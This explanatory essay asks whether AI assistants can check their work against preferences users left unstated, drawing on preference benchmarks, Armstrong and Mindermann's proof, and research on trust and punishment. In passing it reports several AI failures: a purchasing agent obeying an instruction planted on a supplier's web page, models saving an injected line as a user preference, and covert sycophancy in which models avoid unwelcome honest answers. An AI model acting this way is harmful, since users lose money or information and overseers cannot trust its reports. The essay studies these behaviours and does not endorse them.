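# Whether machines can verify that their outputs match unstated human preferences

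## The argument that an AI cannot check what a person left unsaid

When people give someone a task, they state only part of what they want and leave the rest to that person's judgement. They now do the same with AI systems that search, buy and book for them. An *unstated preference* is something a person wants from a result but did not put in the request, whether or not they could have. Writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, disagree about whether a machine can check its work against such preferences. If it cannot, there is a case for leaving many decisions to people.

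Suppose a parent with an eight-month-old baby asks an assistant for the cheapest flight to Lisbon on Friday. The assistant finds one that leaves at 5:50 a.m. and has two changes, with a fare that doesn't cover a suitcase or the baby. This flight meets the request as worded, but the parent also wanted the baby on the plane, room for a pushchair, as few changes as possible, and a price that was still low after extras. She would have paid something for an easier day, though she could not have said how much.

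AI assistants miss unstated constraints fairly often. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) wrote 205 scenarios in which a simple-looking request comes with an unstated constraint, such as a user's accessibility needs or a privacy boundary, and tested 16 models on them in simulated environments. The best model passed 48.3% of the scenarios, though newer models may do better. The models could discover the constraint in every scenario by exploring, so they failed because they didn't look or didn't use the information available. Preferences that leave no trace in the environment are harder to detect.

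### Four kinds of unstated preference

The parent left out some things she could easily have said. If the assistant had asked who was travelling, she would have mentioned the baby. She left that out because it seemed obvious, or because typing with one hand is slow.

Other preferences are hard to put into words even for someone who holds them firmly. The parent can pick out the bearable itinerary when she sees two, but she could not write down how she trades an hour in a departure lounge against twenty euros. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) measured this difficulty for choices under risk. The researchers gave one AI agent a subject's 13 earlier choices and another agent a prompt in which the subject, with money at stake, described how to choose. About half the subjects conveyed their preferences strictly better through their choices, a quarter did so through the prompt, and for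 the remaining quarter it made no difference. Two observed choices were enough to match the prompt's success rate. A day of travel with an infant involves many more variables than a choice under risk, so two past bookings would probably tell an assistant much less.

Other preferences do not exist until the person sees the options. A parent who has never flown with a baby may not know that some seats take a bassinet, and so has no view on whether she wants one. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) models this with a set of features F that might matter (price, departure time, bassinet) and a smaller set S that the user has formed a view about so far. Asking about a feature adds it to S only if the user already understands it. For other features, she first needs examples or an explanation. In a study with 25 people shopping for an imaginary sweater, every participant asked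 for examples or an explanation on at least one of ten features. Participants then stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. These rates may be too high, because the researchers counted any non-empty answer as a preference, and a person may write something down just because someone asked twice.

Finally, a person's preferences can conflict. The parent wants to save money and arrive rested, but no flight this Friday offers both. She may be able to settle on a trade-off. If she can't, she neither prefers one option nor regards the two as equal. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call this a preferential gap in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. Asking her again will not help, because she has no settled answer to give.

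*The self-unalignment problem*, an essay on people whose own motives conflict, gives two examples of what a machine might do with such a conflict. In the first, a man asks an assistant to make him more productive at work, and it makes him stop caring about friends, family and sport. In the second, a woman asks for a holiday destination to visit with her partner. The assistant works out that she would leave him if she reflected for long enough, so it books somewhere horrible to bring on the quarrel. Each assistant went wrong in choosing which of the person's motives to serve. The first put the request above everything else the man cared about, and the second put a wish the woman hadn't recognised above her request. A more accurate picture of the person would not have prevented either mistake.

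### The argument in five steps

The argument for keeping such decisions with people runs as follows.

1. Part of what a person wants from a result is missing from the request.
2. To check the result against that missing part, one needs a standard independent of the guess that produced the result.
3. A machine has no such standard. When it checks its work, it makes a second guess from the same evidence.
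4. People close the gap because they have something to lose if they get it wrong, and because others correct them. A machine has nothing to lose.
5. People should therefore not delegate to a machine the decisions that turn on what they left unsaid.

Hardly anyone disputes that requests are incomplete. To disprove it, someone would have to write a request that left nothing out, and they would run out of time before finishing.

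The demand for an independent standard is less obvious, and a little probability helps. Let E be all the evidence the assistant has about the parent: her words, her past bookings, what other parents tend to want. Let M be the event that the chosen flight suits her, and let C be the verdict of a check that the assistant computes from E alone. Then

P(M | E, C) = P(M | E).

The verdict adds no evidence, because it is based entirely on E. Suppose seven in ten parents who make a request like this one would accept a change of planes. An assistant that rereads the request ten times still has only a 70% estimate that this parent would accept one. If it asks her, the estimate moves close to 0 or 100%, because her reply is new evidence.

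The equation describes a perfect reasoner, which draws every possible inference from E on the first attempt. Real systems don't, and a second pass often catches something the first overlooked, such as a baggage fee. A machine's review of its own work is therefore useful, but it can only correct careless use of the evidence and can't supply what the evidence lacks. Anyone who rejects the demand for independence altogether would have to show that the evidence rarely lacks anything important.

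The third step, the *checking premise*, is the most open to challenge. It is false if the machine can reach a source of evidence that it did not use in its guess, and the person herself is such a source. *AcCoRD* (2026), a test of how agents work with users whose preferences shift, includes a prompt that requires the agent to judge at each step whether it is unsure about any preference relevant to the decision. If it is unsure, it must message the user and may not act in that step; otherwise, it must act without asking. This gives the machine a real check, but only when the agent recognizes that it is unsure. An assistant that wrongly assumed the parent was travelling alone would have no doubt about it, and so would book without asking.

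The fourth step contains the *stake premise*, that a delegate with nothing to lose cannot be trusted with what was left unsaid. *Is hallucination really why AI cannot be trusted?* (2026) contains a version of it, tracing trust between people to the pain and sanctions that follow a breach. A critic could challenge the premise by showing that delegates with a stake do no better than those without one, or that a stake is only one of several ways to make a delegate trustworthy. After all, people rely every day on doctors, lawyers and mechanics whose work they cannot judge. The premise also has a gap, because a stake gives a delegate a reason to check but nothing to check against. A travel agent who fears losing a customer will phone the parent before booking, but it is the parent's answer that lets the agent check the choice, and a machine can make the same call.

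Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion also requires that the person would choose better without the machine, a premise that usually goes unstated. This is doubtful for preferences she has not formed yet. Leaving the choice with a parent does little for her if nobody has told her about bassinets. In a shopping benchmark built by Saracay and colleagues, an agent talks with a simulated user for up to five turns, searches a catalogue and recommends five items. The user then makes the final choice using only the features she has learned to care about. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it had the full list of preferences from the start. When the user was still forming her preferences, the pair ended up with the right item 27.6% of the time. Often the agent's report left out or misdescribed what mattered. In other cases the agent recommended the right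 item but the user could not recognise it. The simulated users learn a feature from one mention and never change their minds, which should have made the task easier than it would be with real people.

### Inferring, verifying and caring

People in this debate tend to confuse three abilities. *Inferring* a preference means forming a guess about it from evidence such as words, past choices or what similar people want. *Verifying* means testing a result against evidence of the preference that is independent of that guess. *Caring*, in the minimal sense that matters here, means letting the preference govern what one does. An assistant could correctly infer that a parent dreads changing planes twice and still book that itinerary because its instructions put price first.

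The best-known text on unstated wishes is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. He imagines an Outcome Pump, a mindless device that resets time until a specified outcome occurs. In his example, your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The Pump can't take instructions in English, so you select her body from a photograph and tell the device to favour futures in which she is further from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air, which satisfies your instruction. You forbid explosions, and she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Each new rule excludes only one of countless bad outcomes, because you wanted her alive, unburned, not terrified, and much else that you never thought to list. Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

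Many readers took this as a forecast that machines would fail to understand what people mean, but language models later understood ordinary requests quite well. Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) made a more careful version of the challenge. Barnett granted that Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had never expected a capable AI to be ignorant of human values. But he argued that they had expected it to be hard to write those values down in a usable form, as a function that sorts good outcomes from bad ones. GPT-4, OpenAI's model of that year, could do roughly this in plain text, about as reliably as an average person, so that part of the problem looked easier than they had thought. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about the outcomes it sorted. In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to his essay calling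 the popular reading a misrepresentation. He wrote that the complexity matters for what one has to get a superintelligence to want, not for what it could predict.

The essay's example supports him on that narrow point, since the Pump has no beliefs that could be mistaken. Barnett's point also holds, because a person who can consult a good summary of human judgement is better off than one who must list every exception by hand. Neither point settles whether a machine can verify that its output matches what a person left unsaid. Barnett's suggestion of asking a model whether an outcome is good comes closest, but the model gives a typical person's judgement, and this parent may be happy to change planes twice to save eighty euros. If the same model also picked the flight, its judgement is not an independent check.

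### Certainty, calibration and confirmation

The strength of the argument depends on what checking means. If it means being certain, the premise that an AI cannot check what a person left unsaid is true. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a version of it for observed behaviour, which fits many different sets of preferences equally well. But people who act for someone else can't be certain either. The parent's own sister could book the wrong flight, so requiring certainty would rule out delegating to people as well as machines.

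A second possible standard is a calibrated probability. A system is calibrated when its confidence matches its record. For example, of the bookings it rates 80% likely to suit the customer, about 80 in 100 do. The parent still can't be certain about Friday's flight, but she can judge how far to rely on the assistant and when to look for herself. Under this standard, the checking premise becomes a factual claim about particular systems that a developer can test.

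An assistant's confidence can be accurate on average but badly wrong for a particular group. Suppose an assistant gives each of 1,000 bookings an 80% chance of satisfying the traveller. Of the 950 travellers without infants, 790 are satisfied, but of the 50 parents with babies, only 10 are. The total is 800 in 1,000, so the assistant is perfectly calibrated overall, even though it was 80% confident about parents and only 20% of them were satisfied. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that a good assistant should recognise when it has no basis for giving any probability, especially when it applies a preference from one setting to another.

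Calibration also depends on someone finding out whether the bookings were good, which leads to the remaining standard, confirmation by the person afterwards. The parent goes to Lisbon and reports that the trip was fine or that it was dreadful. Her report is independent of the assistant's guess, so the checking premise is false wherever a person can tell a good result from a bad one. However, the report comes too late to improve this trip, and it can't help at all with decisions that nobody can undo.

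A user's silence is weak evidence that an output matched what they wanted. Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump has an Emergency Regret Button, and the device steers away from any future in which the user presses it. A burning beam kills the user as he reaches for the button, so it goes unpressed even though the outcome is terrible. AI assistants can also fail without the user objecting. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested what happens when an assistant stores a preference about how its user likes to receive answers. With neutral notes in memory, 4 to 16% of answers missed a critical item. For three models, a note that described the user as anxious and bad with numbers, but requested nothing, raised that share by 7 to 12 percentage points. In another test, a news article contained one line addressed to AI assistants, and two of the models saved it as the user's own preference every time. On most of these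 routes into memory, the user got no sign that anything was missing from the answer. If a summary leaves out a line about infant fares, a parent who never saw that line will confirm that the summary was just what she wanted, and an assistant that checks it against the stored note will find a match.

Confirmation also fails when the assistant has helped form the preference. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that users' satisfaction does not show whether a system respected what they wanted or shaped it. The parent who learns about bassinet seats from the assistant and then buys one will be pleased either way. To tell which happened, someone would have to look at what the assistant told her and what it left out.

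### Preferences or the norms of a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would object that the argument is wrong to focus on preferences, because people construct their preferences from deeper values and reasons, change them, and take many of them from those around them. They think an AI system should instead answer to the norms of its role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. For a general assistant, that means the ideal of a good assistant, who admits ignorance, does not pretend to know which of two incomparable options is better, and declines to harm others. This would weaken the checking premise considerably, because an outsider who knows nothing about the parent's mind can still look up whether the assistant asked who was travelling and disclosed the baggage fee. *Positive Alignment* (2026) accepts that the norms of a role may sometimes override preferences, while *Align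 AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) warns that a negotiation among people with bad values may just ratify those values. The objection is weaker in the case of the flight, however, because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves list travel planning among the narrow tasks where matching preferences is acceptable, since people there usually know how to weigh cost against comfort. They also grant that an assistant trained on the norms of its role still has to learn what each user prefers, so a good assistant would still have to find out about the baby.

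## An essay on why an agent with nothing to lose cannot be trusted

An essay posted in August 2026 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who study how to do the most good, traces trust between people to pain and sanctions. The first part reports existing research, and the author presents the rest as a hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns both disputed premises, the author's claims that an AI has nothing to lose and that nobody has a standard to check it against.

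The essay begins with the difficulty of judging an AI from its behaviour. A model may answer fluently without knowing the answer, because developers' tests often reward a plausible guess over an admission of ignorance. It can also do well on the measure its developers chose without achieving the goal they had in mind. Researchers who search a model's internal workings may find a hidden goal, but if they find none, they can't tell whether there was none or they missed it.

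People's intentions are as hidden as a machine's. The parent cannot see into her sister's mind, yet she would let her sister book the flight to Lisbon. The author reasons that if trust doesn't depend on seeing what another person intends, it must depend on something outside that person.

### The group behind the person

The essay attributes that support to a group that notices when its members break a norm and pushes them back toward it. If the sister took the money and booked nothing, the family would be upset, talk about it and remember it for years, without anyone planning it. The essay cites psychological research finding that one betrayal outweighs a long record of honesty, whereas one failure does little harm to a reputation for competence.

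Feelings drive this mechanism. Human ancestors depended on one another to survive, and on the standard evolutionary account this left their descendants with guilt when they harm others and fear of being shut out. Guilt and unease prompt people to correct their behaviour, though the author doesn't claim that guilt makes people judge correctly and admits that they commit massacres in spite of it. An AI feels neither guilt nor unease and loses nothing if people turn against it, so nothing inside it prompts a correction when its trained behaviour breaks down.

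In the last step, the author concludes that most of the mechanism is unwritten, because people often hold a moral view firmly without being able to name the principle behind it. Developers who write rules for a model, or reward it for approved answers, can therefore pass on only the part that people have expressed. Nor can anyone check the result, because even a researcher who could read a model's internals perfectly would have no written description of the human mechanism to compare them with.

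The essay answers two objections. The first is that companies do well enough on written rules, but in a company a person's unease takes over where the rules run out. The second is that some AI systems learn by gaining and losing reward, but a designer wrote that reward, whereas humans came to have something to lose through long selection among creatures who needed one another. The essay's conclusion covers only present systems. It suggests that an AI might come to deserve trust if it wanted to persist and could do so only through its relationship with people. A wish to persist without that dependence would make it more dangerous.

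The claim about a missing standard applies only to telling whether an AI has something like a conscience. The parent needs a standard for telling whether a flight suits her, and she can often supply that by answering a question. So the checking premise doesn't follow, even if the claim about conscience is true.

The claim about training has a similar gap. People express their unease in written complaints, apologies and judgments of one another, and a model can learn from these to predict what will upset someone without being upset itself. The author would reply that nothing in the model holds it back when the prediction fails. That reply depends on the premise that an agent must have something to lose to be trusted, and so on the evidence that sanctions make people treat one another better.

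### What the punishment experiment measured

Much of that evidence comes from an experiment that the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published in 2002. They used a public goods game, in which the group does best if everyone gives but each player does best by keeping their money. *Punish or perish?*, Sigmund's review of such work, illustrates the game with six players who have $10 each. The experimenter triples whatever they put into a common pool and divides it equally among all six. If everyone gives everything, each player ends with $30. If one player keeps her $10 while the others give theirs, she ends with $35 and they end with $25 each. If nobody gives, they all stay at $10.

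Fehr and Gächter's participants played six rounds of a game like this, then six rounds with a second stage in which players could pay to punish one another. Each unit a punisher spent cost the target three. The experimenters formed new groups for every round, so nobody met the same player twice and no punisher could profit if the target behaved better afterwards. Elster (2005), in *Fehr on Altruism, Emotion, and Norms*, explains that such punishment counts as altruistic in its effects because if A punishes B, the benefit goes to C, who meets B in a later round.

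People punished others anyway, mostly those who had given little, and Fehr and Gächter attributed this to anger at free riders. According to Sigmund, average contributions in their experiments started slightly above half of each player's money without punishment and close to 60% with it. Over the rounds, contributions fell when players couldn't punish and rose when they could. But punishment was expensive, and average income was usually lower in the rounds that allowed it.

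Sigmund says that contributions climbed to almost 100% even among strangers, which may overstate the effect. *Is Strong Reciprocity a Maladaptation?* (Fehr and Henrich, 2003) gives figures from a separate experiment that Fehr and Gächter published in 2000. When punishment was available, players who stayed in the same group contributed 95% of their money, but those in one-shot encounters contributed between 60 and 70%. Sanctions still worked between strangers, but the highest levels of cooperation depended largely on people meeting again.

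These results support part of the essay. People who stood to lose something gave more, and others were willing to impose the loss at their own expense. But the players could see what everyone had given. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, found that the further players fell below the group's standard, the more heavily others punished them. Punishing people this way requires a standard and a way to measure the shortfall. If the sister books a flight with nowhere to put the pushchair, and nobody had thought of it, the family can't see a shortfall until the parent reaches the gate. The experiment tested whether people will enforce a norm when they can easily detect a breach, which is hard to do when preferences are unstated.

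Punishment can also push people towards behaviour that does their group no good. It did so in the experiment in *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (2017), where contributions did not benefit the group. Of the 116 subjects who could punish, 83 did so at least once, and average contributions rose from 1.6 to 5.6 units in one version of the game and from 0.7 to 3.4 in another. A delegate who fears the group's disapproval will try to meet the group's expectations, which may differ from what this parent wants. If her family thinks sensible people never pay extra for a direct flight, the sister has a reason to book the route with two changes.

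The mechanism also depends on the cost of punishing, though the essay's description of it as automatic might suggest otherwise. In *Cultural evolution in the laboratory* (2025), contributions stayed high over successive generations of players when punishing cost one cent, but had fallen to a fairly low level after nine generations when it cost five cents.

### Trust and reliance

In 1986 the philosopher Annette Baier drew a related distinction between trusting someone and merely relying on them. In her example, Immanuel Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he overslept, they might be disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because he had made no commitment to them. Trusting someone means counting on their good will, so a person who trusts can be betrayed.

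Mark Ryan applied the distinction between trust and reliance to AI in 2020, considering three accounts of trust. On the first, trusting someone means rationally predicting that they will do what one expects. AI can satisfy this account, but Ryan argued that it describes only reliance. The other two require either that the trusted party act from good will or that others can hold it responsible, and he argued that AI meets neither requirement. He also worried that talk of trustworthy AI lets the people who build and use it escape responsibility. The essay accepts Ryan's conclusion but holds that even an AI with the missing properties could not be trusted, because it would still lack a group to correct it.

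Elster defines trust more thinly, as not taking precautions even though the other party might act in a way that would justify them. On this definition, the parent trusts the assistant if she lets it pay without looking at the itinerary, whatever the assistant is like inside. Baier and Ryan explain what kind of wrong the parent has suffered if the booking goes badly, and whether she has anyone to resent, but not how often it will go badly. A person can sensibly rely on something incapable of betraying her, and the decision to delegate usually depends on whether that reliance is sensible.

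People drive across bridges without a thought, though a bridge has nothing to lose if it falls. The essay grants this, but replies that one should ask what pain contributes in the cases where it matters. A better reason for treating bridges differently is that engineers can write down what a bridge has to do, such as carry a lorry of a given weight in a given wind, and inspectors can test it. The parent cannot write a similarly testable specification for a tolerable day of travel.

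The bridge is therefore a counterexample to the broad claim that people should never rely on something that has nothing to lose. It does not settle the narrower claim about requirements that nobody has stated. But that case differs because there is no test for such requirements, and giving the bridge a stake would not provide one.

### Stakes that pull the wrong way

A human delegate's interests rarely match those of the person they serve. A travel agent may fear losing a customer, but he may also earn a higher commission on the flight with two changes. At Barings, the London bank that collapsed in 1995, a trader with much to lose kept hiding his losses. When people say that a delegate has a stake, they tend to mean only the delegate's incentives to serve well.

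Economists study this problem as one between a principal, who hands over a task, and an agent, who carries it out. Michael Jensen and William Meckling showed in 1976 that this arrangement has costs whenever the two differ in interests or information. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, summarise the three kinds: the principal pays to monitor the agent, the agent pays to give assurances of good conduct, and some loss remains because the agent still decides differently than the principal would have.

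A threatened penalty can even make an agent less cooperative. Elster describes an experiment by Fehr and Bettina Rockenbach in which an investor could send up to ten units to a trustee. The experimenters tripled the sum, and the trustee chose how much to send back. In one condition, the investor could announce in advance a fine of four units for returning too little. Trustees sent back the least when the investor threatened the fine, the most when the investor could have threatened it but chose not to, and an amount in between when no fine was possible. They probably took the threat as a sign of distrust, and a machine need not react the same way. Still, the result counts against the idea that giving an agent more to lose reliably makes it more careful.

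Darapaneni and colleagues hold that an artificial agent has no interests of its own. If so, it would have an advantage over the travel agent, because it wouldn't prefer leisure to work or take a commission, and the usual source of conflict would disappear. But pay, a standard remedy for such conflicts, would also be useless because the agent would have no interests to align.

A principal can still incur losses when its agent's aims don't conflict with its own. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) cites a result from contract theory that if neither side knew anything the other didn't, the principal could write a contract that perfectly controlled even an agent with opposed aims. Darapaneni and colleagues consider the case where the aims don't conflict but the knowledge still differs. They find three gaps: the principal can't write the objective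 out in full, the agent acts on information the principal never sees, and the principal sees results without the steps that led to them.

The essay's example is a purchasing agent that compares suppliers' prices. One supplier's web page contains an instruction to any reader to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent complies and places forty orders with the remaining supplier, at 20% above the market price, before anyone reviews them. The firm loses as much money as it would if a clerk had betrayed it by taking a bribe to place the same orders, although the agent gained nothing and simply acted on bad information.

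Loss without conflict also builds up when one agent passes work to another. Darapaneni and colleagues suppose that each handover loses a small share ε of what the principal meant. After k handovers, the lost share is

1 − (1 − ε)^k.

With ε at 3%, five handovers lose about 14% and ten lose about 26%. The 3% is illustrative, since nobody has measured the real rate. The formula also assumes that later agents never recover what earlier ones dropped, though an assistant could recover some of it by going back to the parent. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) lists this kind of onward delegation among four lasting problems of agency. The others are unequal information, the limits of an agent's authority, and loyalty, which is the only one of the four directly about what the agent wants.

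When a preference is unstated, the parent holds the missing information, so far as anyone does, whereas economists usually worry about what the agent knows and conceals. She might hide her budget from the travel agent, in case he spends all of it, but she has no reason to hide information from an assistant that wants nothing for itself. An agent without interests should therefore find it easier to learn what she wants by asking, although asking won't reveal a preference that she can't express or hasn't formed.

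### Whether current models have interests

The advantage depends on AI systems having no interests of their own, and recent evidence complicates that assumption. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models from ten providers repeated choices between two tasks. Earlier studies had mostly asked models what they would prefer, but here each model had to start on the task it picked, so its choice had a consequence.

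The researchers ran three experiments:

- Models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, with the longer one exactly twice the length. Some tasks were tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, and others were creative, such as writing metaphors.
- Models chose which of two questions to answer. The set held 180 real questions from the website Quora and 20 synthetic "leisure" questions, which the researchers had worked out backwards from what models write when left free to write anything.
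- Models chose between pieces of professional work from different sectors, taken from GDPval, a collection of job tasks compiled by OpenAI.

Models were more likely to pick the short version of tedious work than of creative work, and this difference was larger in more capable models. Nearly all preferred the leisure questions. All 20 tended to avoid questions that asked them to make an ethical judgement or recommend a product or service, which is close to what the parent wants from her assistant.

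The most important finding for delegation is covert sycophancy, the researchers' term for models avoiding questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The effect was −310 points on the Elo scale, which is also used to rate chess players. At that gap, a model would pick such a question over an otherwise similar one at the study's baseline level about one time in seven. Wang and colleagues suggest that training against open flattery may have made the tendency less visible, so that a model now avoids the subject where it would once have praised the user.

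The results call for caution, partly because language models labelled the questions and agreed only moderately on which features each had. The models also favoured well-written questions, so the liking for leisure questions may partly be a liking for another model's phrasing. Several models heavily favoured the option in one position, either first or second, and the researchers corrected the scores for this. Most importantly, a forced choice between two questions is unlike ordinary use, where the assistant has only one request. The study doesn't show that an assistant will dodge that request or do it badly.

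Even taken at face value, these dispositions don't give the model a stake in the result. In the argument about delegation, a stake is something the decision maker loses if the result is wrong for the person. Wang and colleagues use the word to mean the task the model will have to do next. A model that would rather write metaphors than sort words has a preference about its own work, so it loses nothing when the parent spends six hours in an airport with a crying baby.

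A preference could become a stake if someone tied it to results, for instance by offering a model the tasks it likes in return for good work. Wang and colleagues mention that Zhou and Ackerman tried using models' preferences as incentives and found no reliable effect on performance. The essay's author would also require a loss that the model feels, and Wang and colleagues take no position on whether models feel anything.

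So the claim that AI has no interests of its own is too simple. If a tendency to make certain choices counts as an interest, current models have some interests, and a few of them could work against the user. Suppose the parent asks whether the 5:50 flight is a good idea. She won't like the honest answer, and an assistant that tends to avoid unwelcome answers might tell her about check-in times instead. Wang and colleagues did not test this, but if it happens, the assistant would have one of the travel agent's faults without his fear of losing her business.

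### What a stake can supply

An agent can have something to lose and still not know what someone prefers, which is why the travel agent has to phone the parent. Even close relatives who choose for patients make mistakes about what the patient wants, however much they care.

Having something to lose can make an agent try harder. Someone who dreads a bad outcome will look for ways it might happen, including ways that no instruction mentions. A rule that makes the assistant ask when it is unsure achieves part of this, but the sister may also lie awake and suddenly wonder where the baby will sleep. A model may be able to learn to search as widely without worrying. Developers can test this by counting how often it finds a problem that its instructions didn't mention.

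A stake can also give other people a reason to trust an agent. The parent can't watch the travel agent work, but she knows what he has to lose and can guess that he will take some care. She can't make that guess about an assistant with nothing to lose, so she needs another reason to trust it, such as a record of past results or a company that pays when the booking is wrong. Liability and reputation can give the company a stake, but both depend on someone noticing the failure, and people often don't notice when an unstated preference goes unmet.

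The essay is right that guilt doesn't depend on anyone else noticing the mistake, a point agency theory tends to miss. A sister who realised on the day that she had booked the wrong flight would feel bad even if the parent never complained, and she would be more careful next time. But to realise her mistake, she needs some evidence of what the parent wanted.

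## A proof that behaviour alone does not reveal preferences

The easiest evidence to collect about what someone wants is what they have already chosen. A travel site's records can show that a customer has booked aisle seats for years, without anyone having to ask her. Economists have long inferred preferences from purchases in this way. The machine-learning version is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a person's goals from their actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no program can do this from behaviour alone, however much behaviour it observes.

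### Policies, rewards and planners

The proof needs three definitions:

- A *policy*, written π, is a complete account of what a person does, with an action for every situation they could be in.
- A *reward function*, R, gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, which is higher the more the person wants it.
- A *planner*, p, turns wants into actions. It takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all of the person's good sense, bad habits and mistakes.

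A planner p and a reward function R together explain a person's behaviour π if p(R) = π. The observer sees only π and has to work out both p and R, like someone who knows the product of two numbers and has to work out both numbers.

The theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p gives p(R) = π. The proof uses a planner that ignores its reward function and always returns π. This planner works with any R, so an observer who allows every planner can't rule out any reward function, or any account of what the person wants, from behaviour alone.

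### Tea or coffee

Suppose a man picks tea over coffee every morning. Three explanations fit his behaviour, and each is a simple case of a pair that Armstrong and Mindermann construct for any policy.

| Explanation | How he chooses | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | What he picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea lover | Takes the option with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Tea |
| Contrarian | Takes the option with the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Tea |
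| Creature of habit | Takes tea whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Tea |

A helper would bring the tea lover tea and the contrarian coffee, and the creature of habit wouldn't mind either way. A wrong guess can lead to a large loss. Whatever a helper does without knowing the reward function, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible helper could.

Watching him for longer doesn't help, because all three explanations predict tea with certainty. If an observer starts out 90% sure that he is a tea lover, 9% that he is a creature of habit and 1% that he is a contrarian, those numbers will be the same after a thousand mornings. The proof goes further and assumes that the observer already knows the whole policy, so seeing more choices would add no information.

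An observer could move the tea to the far end of the room as a further test. If the man walks over to get it, he may want it, but a contrarian who dislikes both tea and walking would do the same, and so would a man whose habit includes the walk. Each new test can rule out one version of an explanation, but another version always fits the result. The man could also say that he likes tea, but speaking is an action too, and a contrarian who also speaks against his preferences would say the same thing. So even asking a person what they want requires assuming that their answers reflect their wants.

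An assistant could thus predict every booking a customer makes and still have no evidence about which explanation is right, because all three give the same forecast. This matters when the assistant has to choose for her, or improve on what she would have done herself.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't win

Occam's razor does not rule out the contrarian, absurd as the character is. Scientists usually use this principle, which favours simple explanations, to reject absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Turning any explanation into its opposite adds only two minus signs to the program, one to reverse the person's wants and one to reverse how the person acts on them. So whatever the man's true wants are, an explanation with exactly the opposite wants is about as simple.

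The explanation that the man is a creature of habit is also nearly as short as any explanation can be. Any explanation that fits must be able to generate his behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program that does so. The habit explanation is that program plus a line or two. These results assume a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly, as ordinary languages can.

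Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the explanation most people would call reasonable is longer than the absurd ones, because it must record which of a person's quirks are mistakes. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for chocolate and wine. A program that reproduces this behaviour only has to output the right prices. A reasonable explanation must also classify the influence of the digits as a mistake, but not the willingness to pay more for better chocolate.

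This is the weakest part of their case. Human behaviour is complicated, and the shortest program for it might work through wants and a way of pursuing them. The reasonable explanation would then be among the shortest, but its mirror image would be only slightly longer. On the usual weighting, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability. If the minus signs add two bits, the mirror image has a fifth of the two explanations' combined probability, and no amount of observation will reduce that share.

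### Looking inside the chooser

One way around this problem is to look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and only the two remaining tens would beat her. Bob has been betting confidently. She calls, which ends the hand. She may want Bob's money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his manner that he holds the tens.

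Alice's call fits both explanations, but she would use a different procedure in each. If her procedure calculates odds from the cards, she is probably after the money. To find this out, an observer would have to read the procedure and know which part of it stands for the cards and which for Bob's manner. Nobody has labelled the parts of Alice's brain in the way a programmer can label the parts of a program.

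### How people manage it

People work out each other's wants all the time, which seems to contradict the theorem. A waiter who has seen the man order tea for a month brings him tea, and the man is pleased. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but the theorem applies to waiters as well as programs, so they infer that people start with assumptions they did not get from observation. They call these *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour, such as the waiter's unexamined assumption that his customer is not a contrarian.

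Armstrong's explanation is that people evolved similar mental mechanisms for interpreting one another. Two observers usually agree about what a third person wants because they interpret him in the same way, and he tends to agree with them because he interprets himself that way too.

People don't all interpret behaviour using the same assumptions, however. A 1984 study by the psychologist Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behaviour. In another experiment, people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Shared assumptions should also work best in familiar situations, where people have had practice, and even people who agree can be wrong.

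### Whether a model picks up the same assumptions

A language model has not evolved among people, but it could learn the assumptions that link behaviour to preferences by training on the large amount of text people write. Novels, complaints and advice columns describe what people did and then state what they wanted, so a model could pick up the assumptions by imitating those conclusions. The theorem doesn't prevent this, because the model copies people's interpretations and doesn't have to derive them from behaviour.

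Researchers can test whether a model has done so by showing it and a group of people the same ambiguous choices and comparing their interpretations. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, using 47 choices from an earlier psychology experiment. In each, someone had picked one group of sweets over others, and the task was to rank the choices by how strongly they suggested a liking for one particular sweet. For instance, giving up two other sweets to get it suggests a stronger liking than taking it when nothing else is on offer. The ranking by OpenAI's GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.97 with people's when the model reasoned in writing first, and 0.65 when it did not, where 1 would mean an identical order.

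A high score here could just mean that the model had learned a textbook theory of rational choice, which people's rankings also follow closely. A second version of the task, with electric shocks in place of sweets, is more revealing because people's rankings differed more from the theory. GPT-4o's rankings had a correlation of 0.87 with people's but at most 0.74 with the rational models. So it seems to have learned something about how people interpret choices that the theory doesn't capture.

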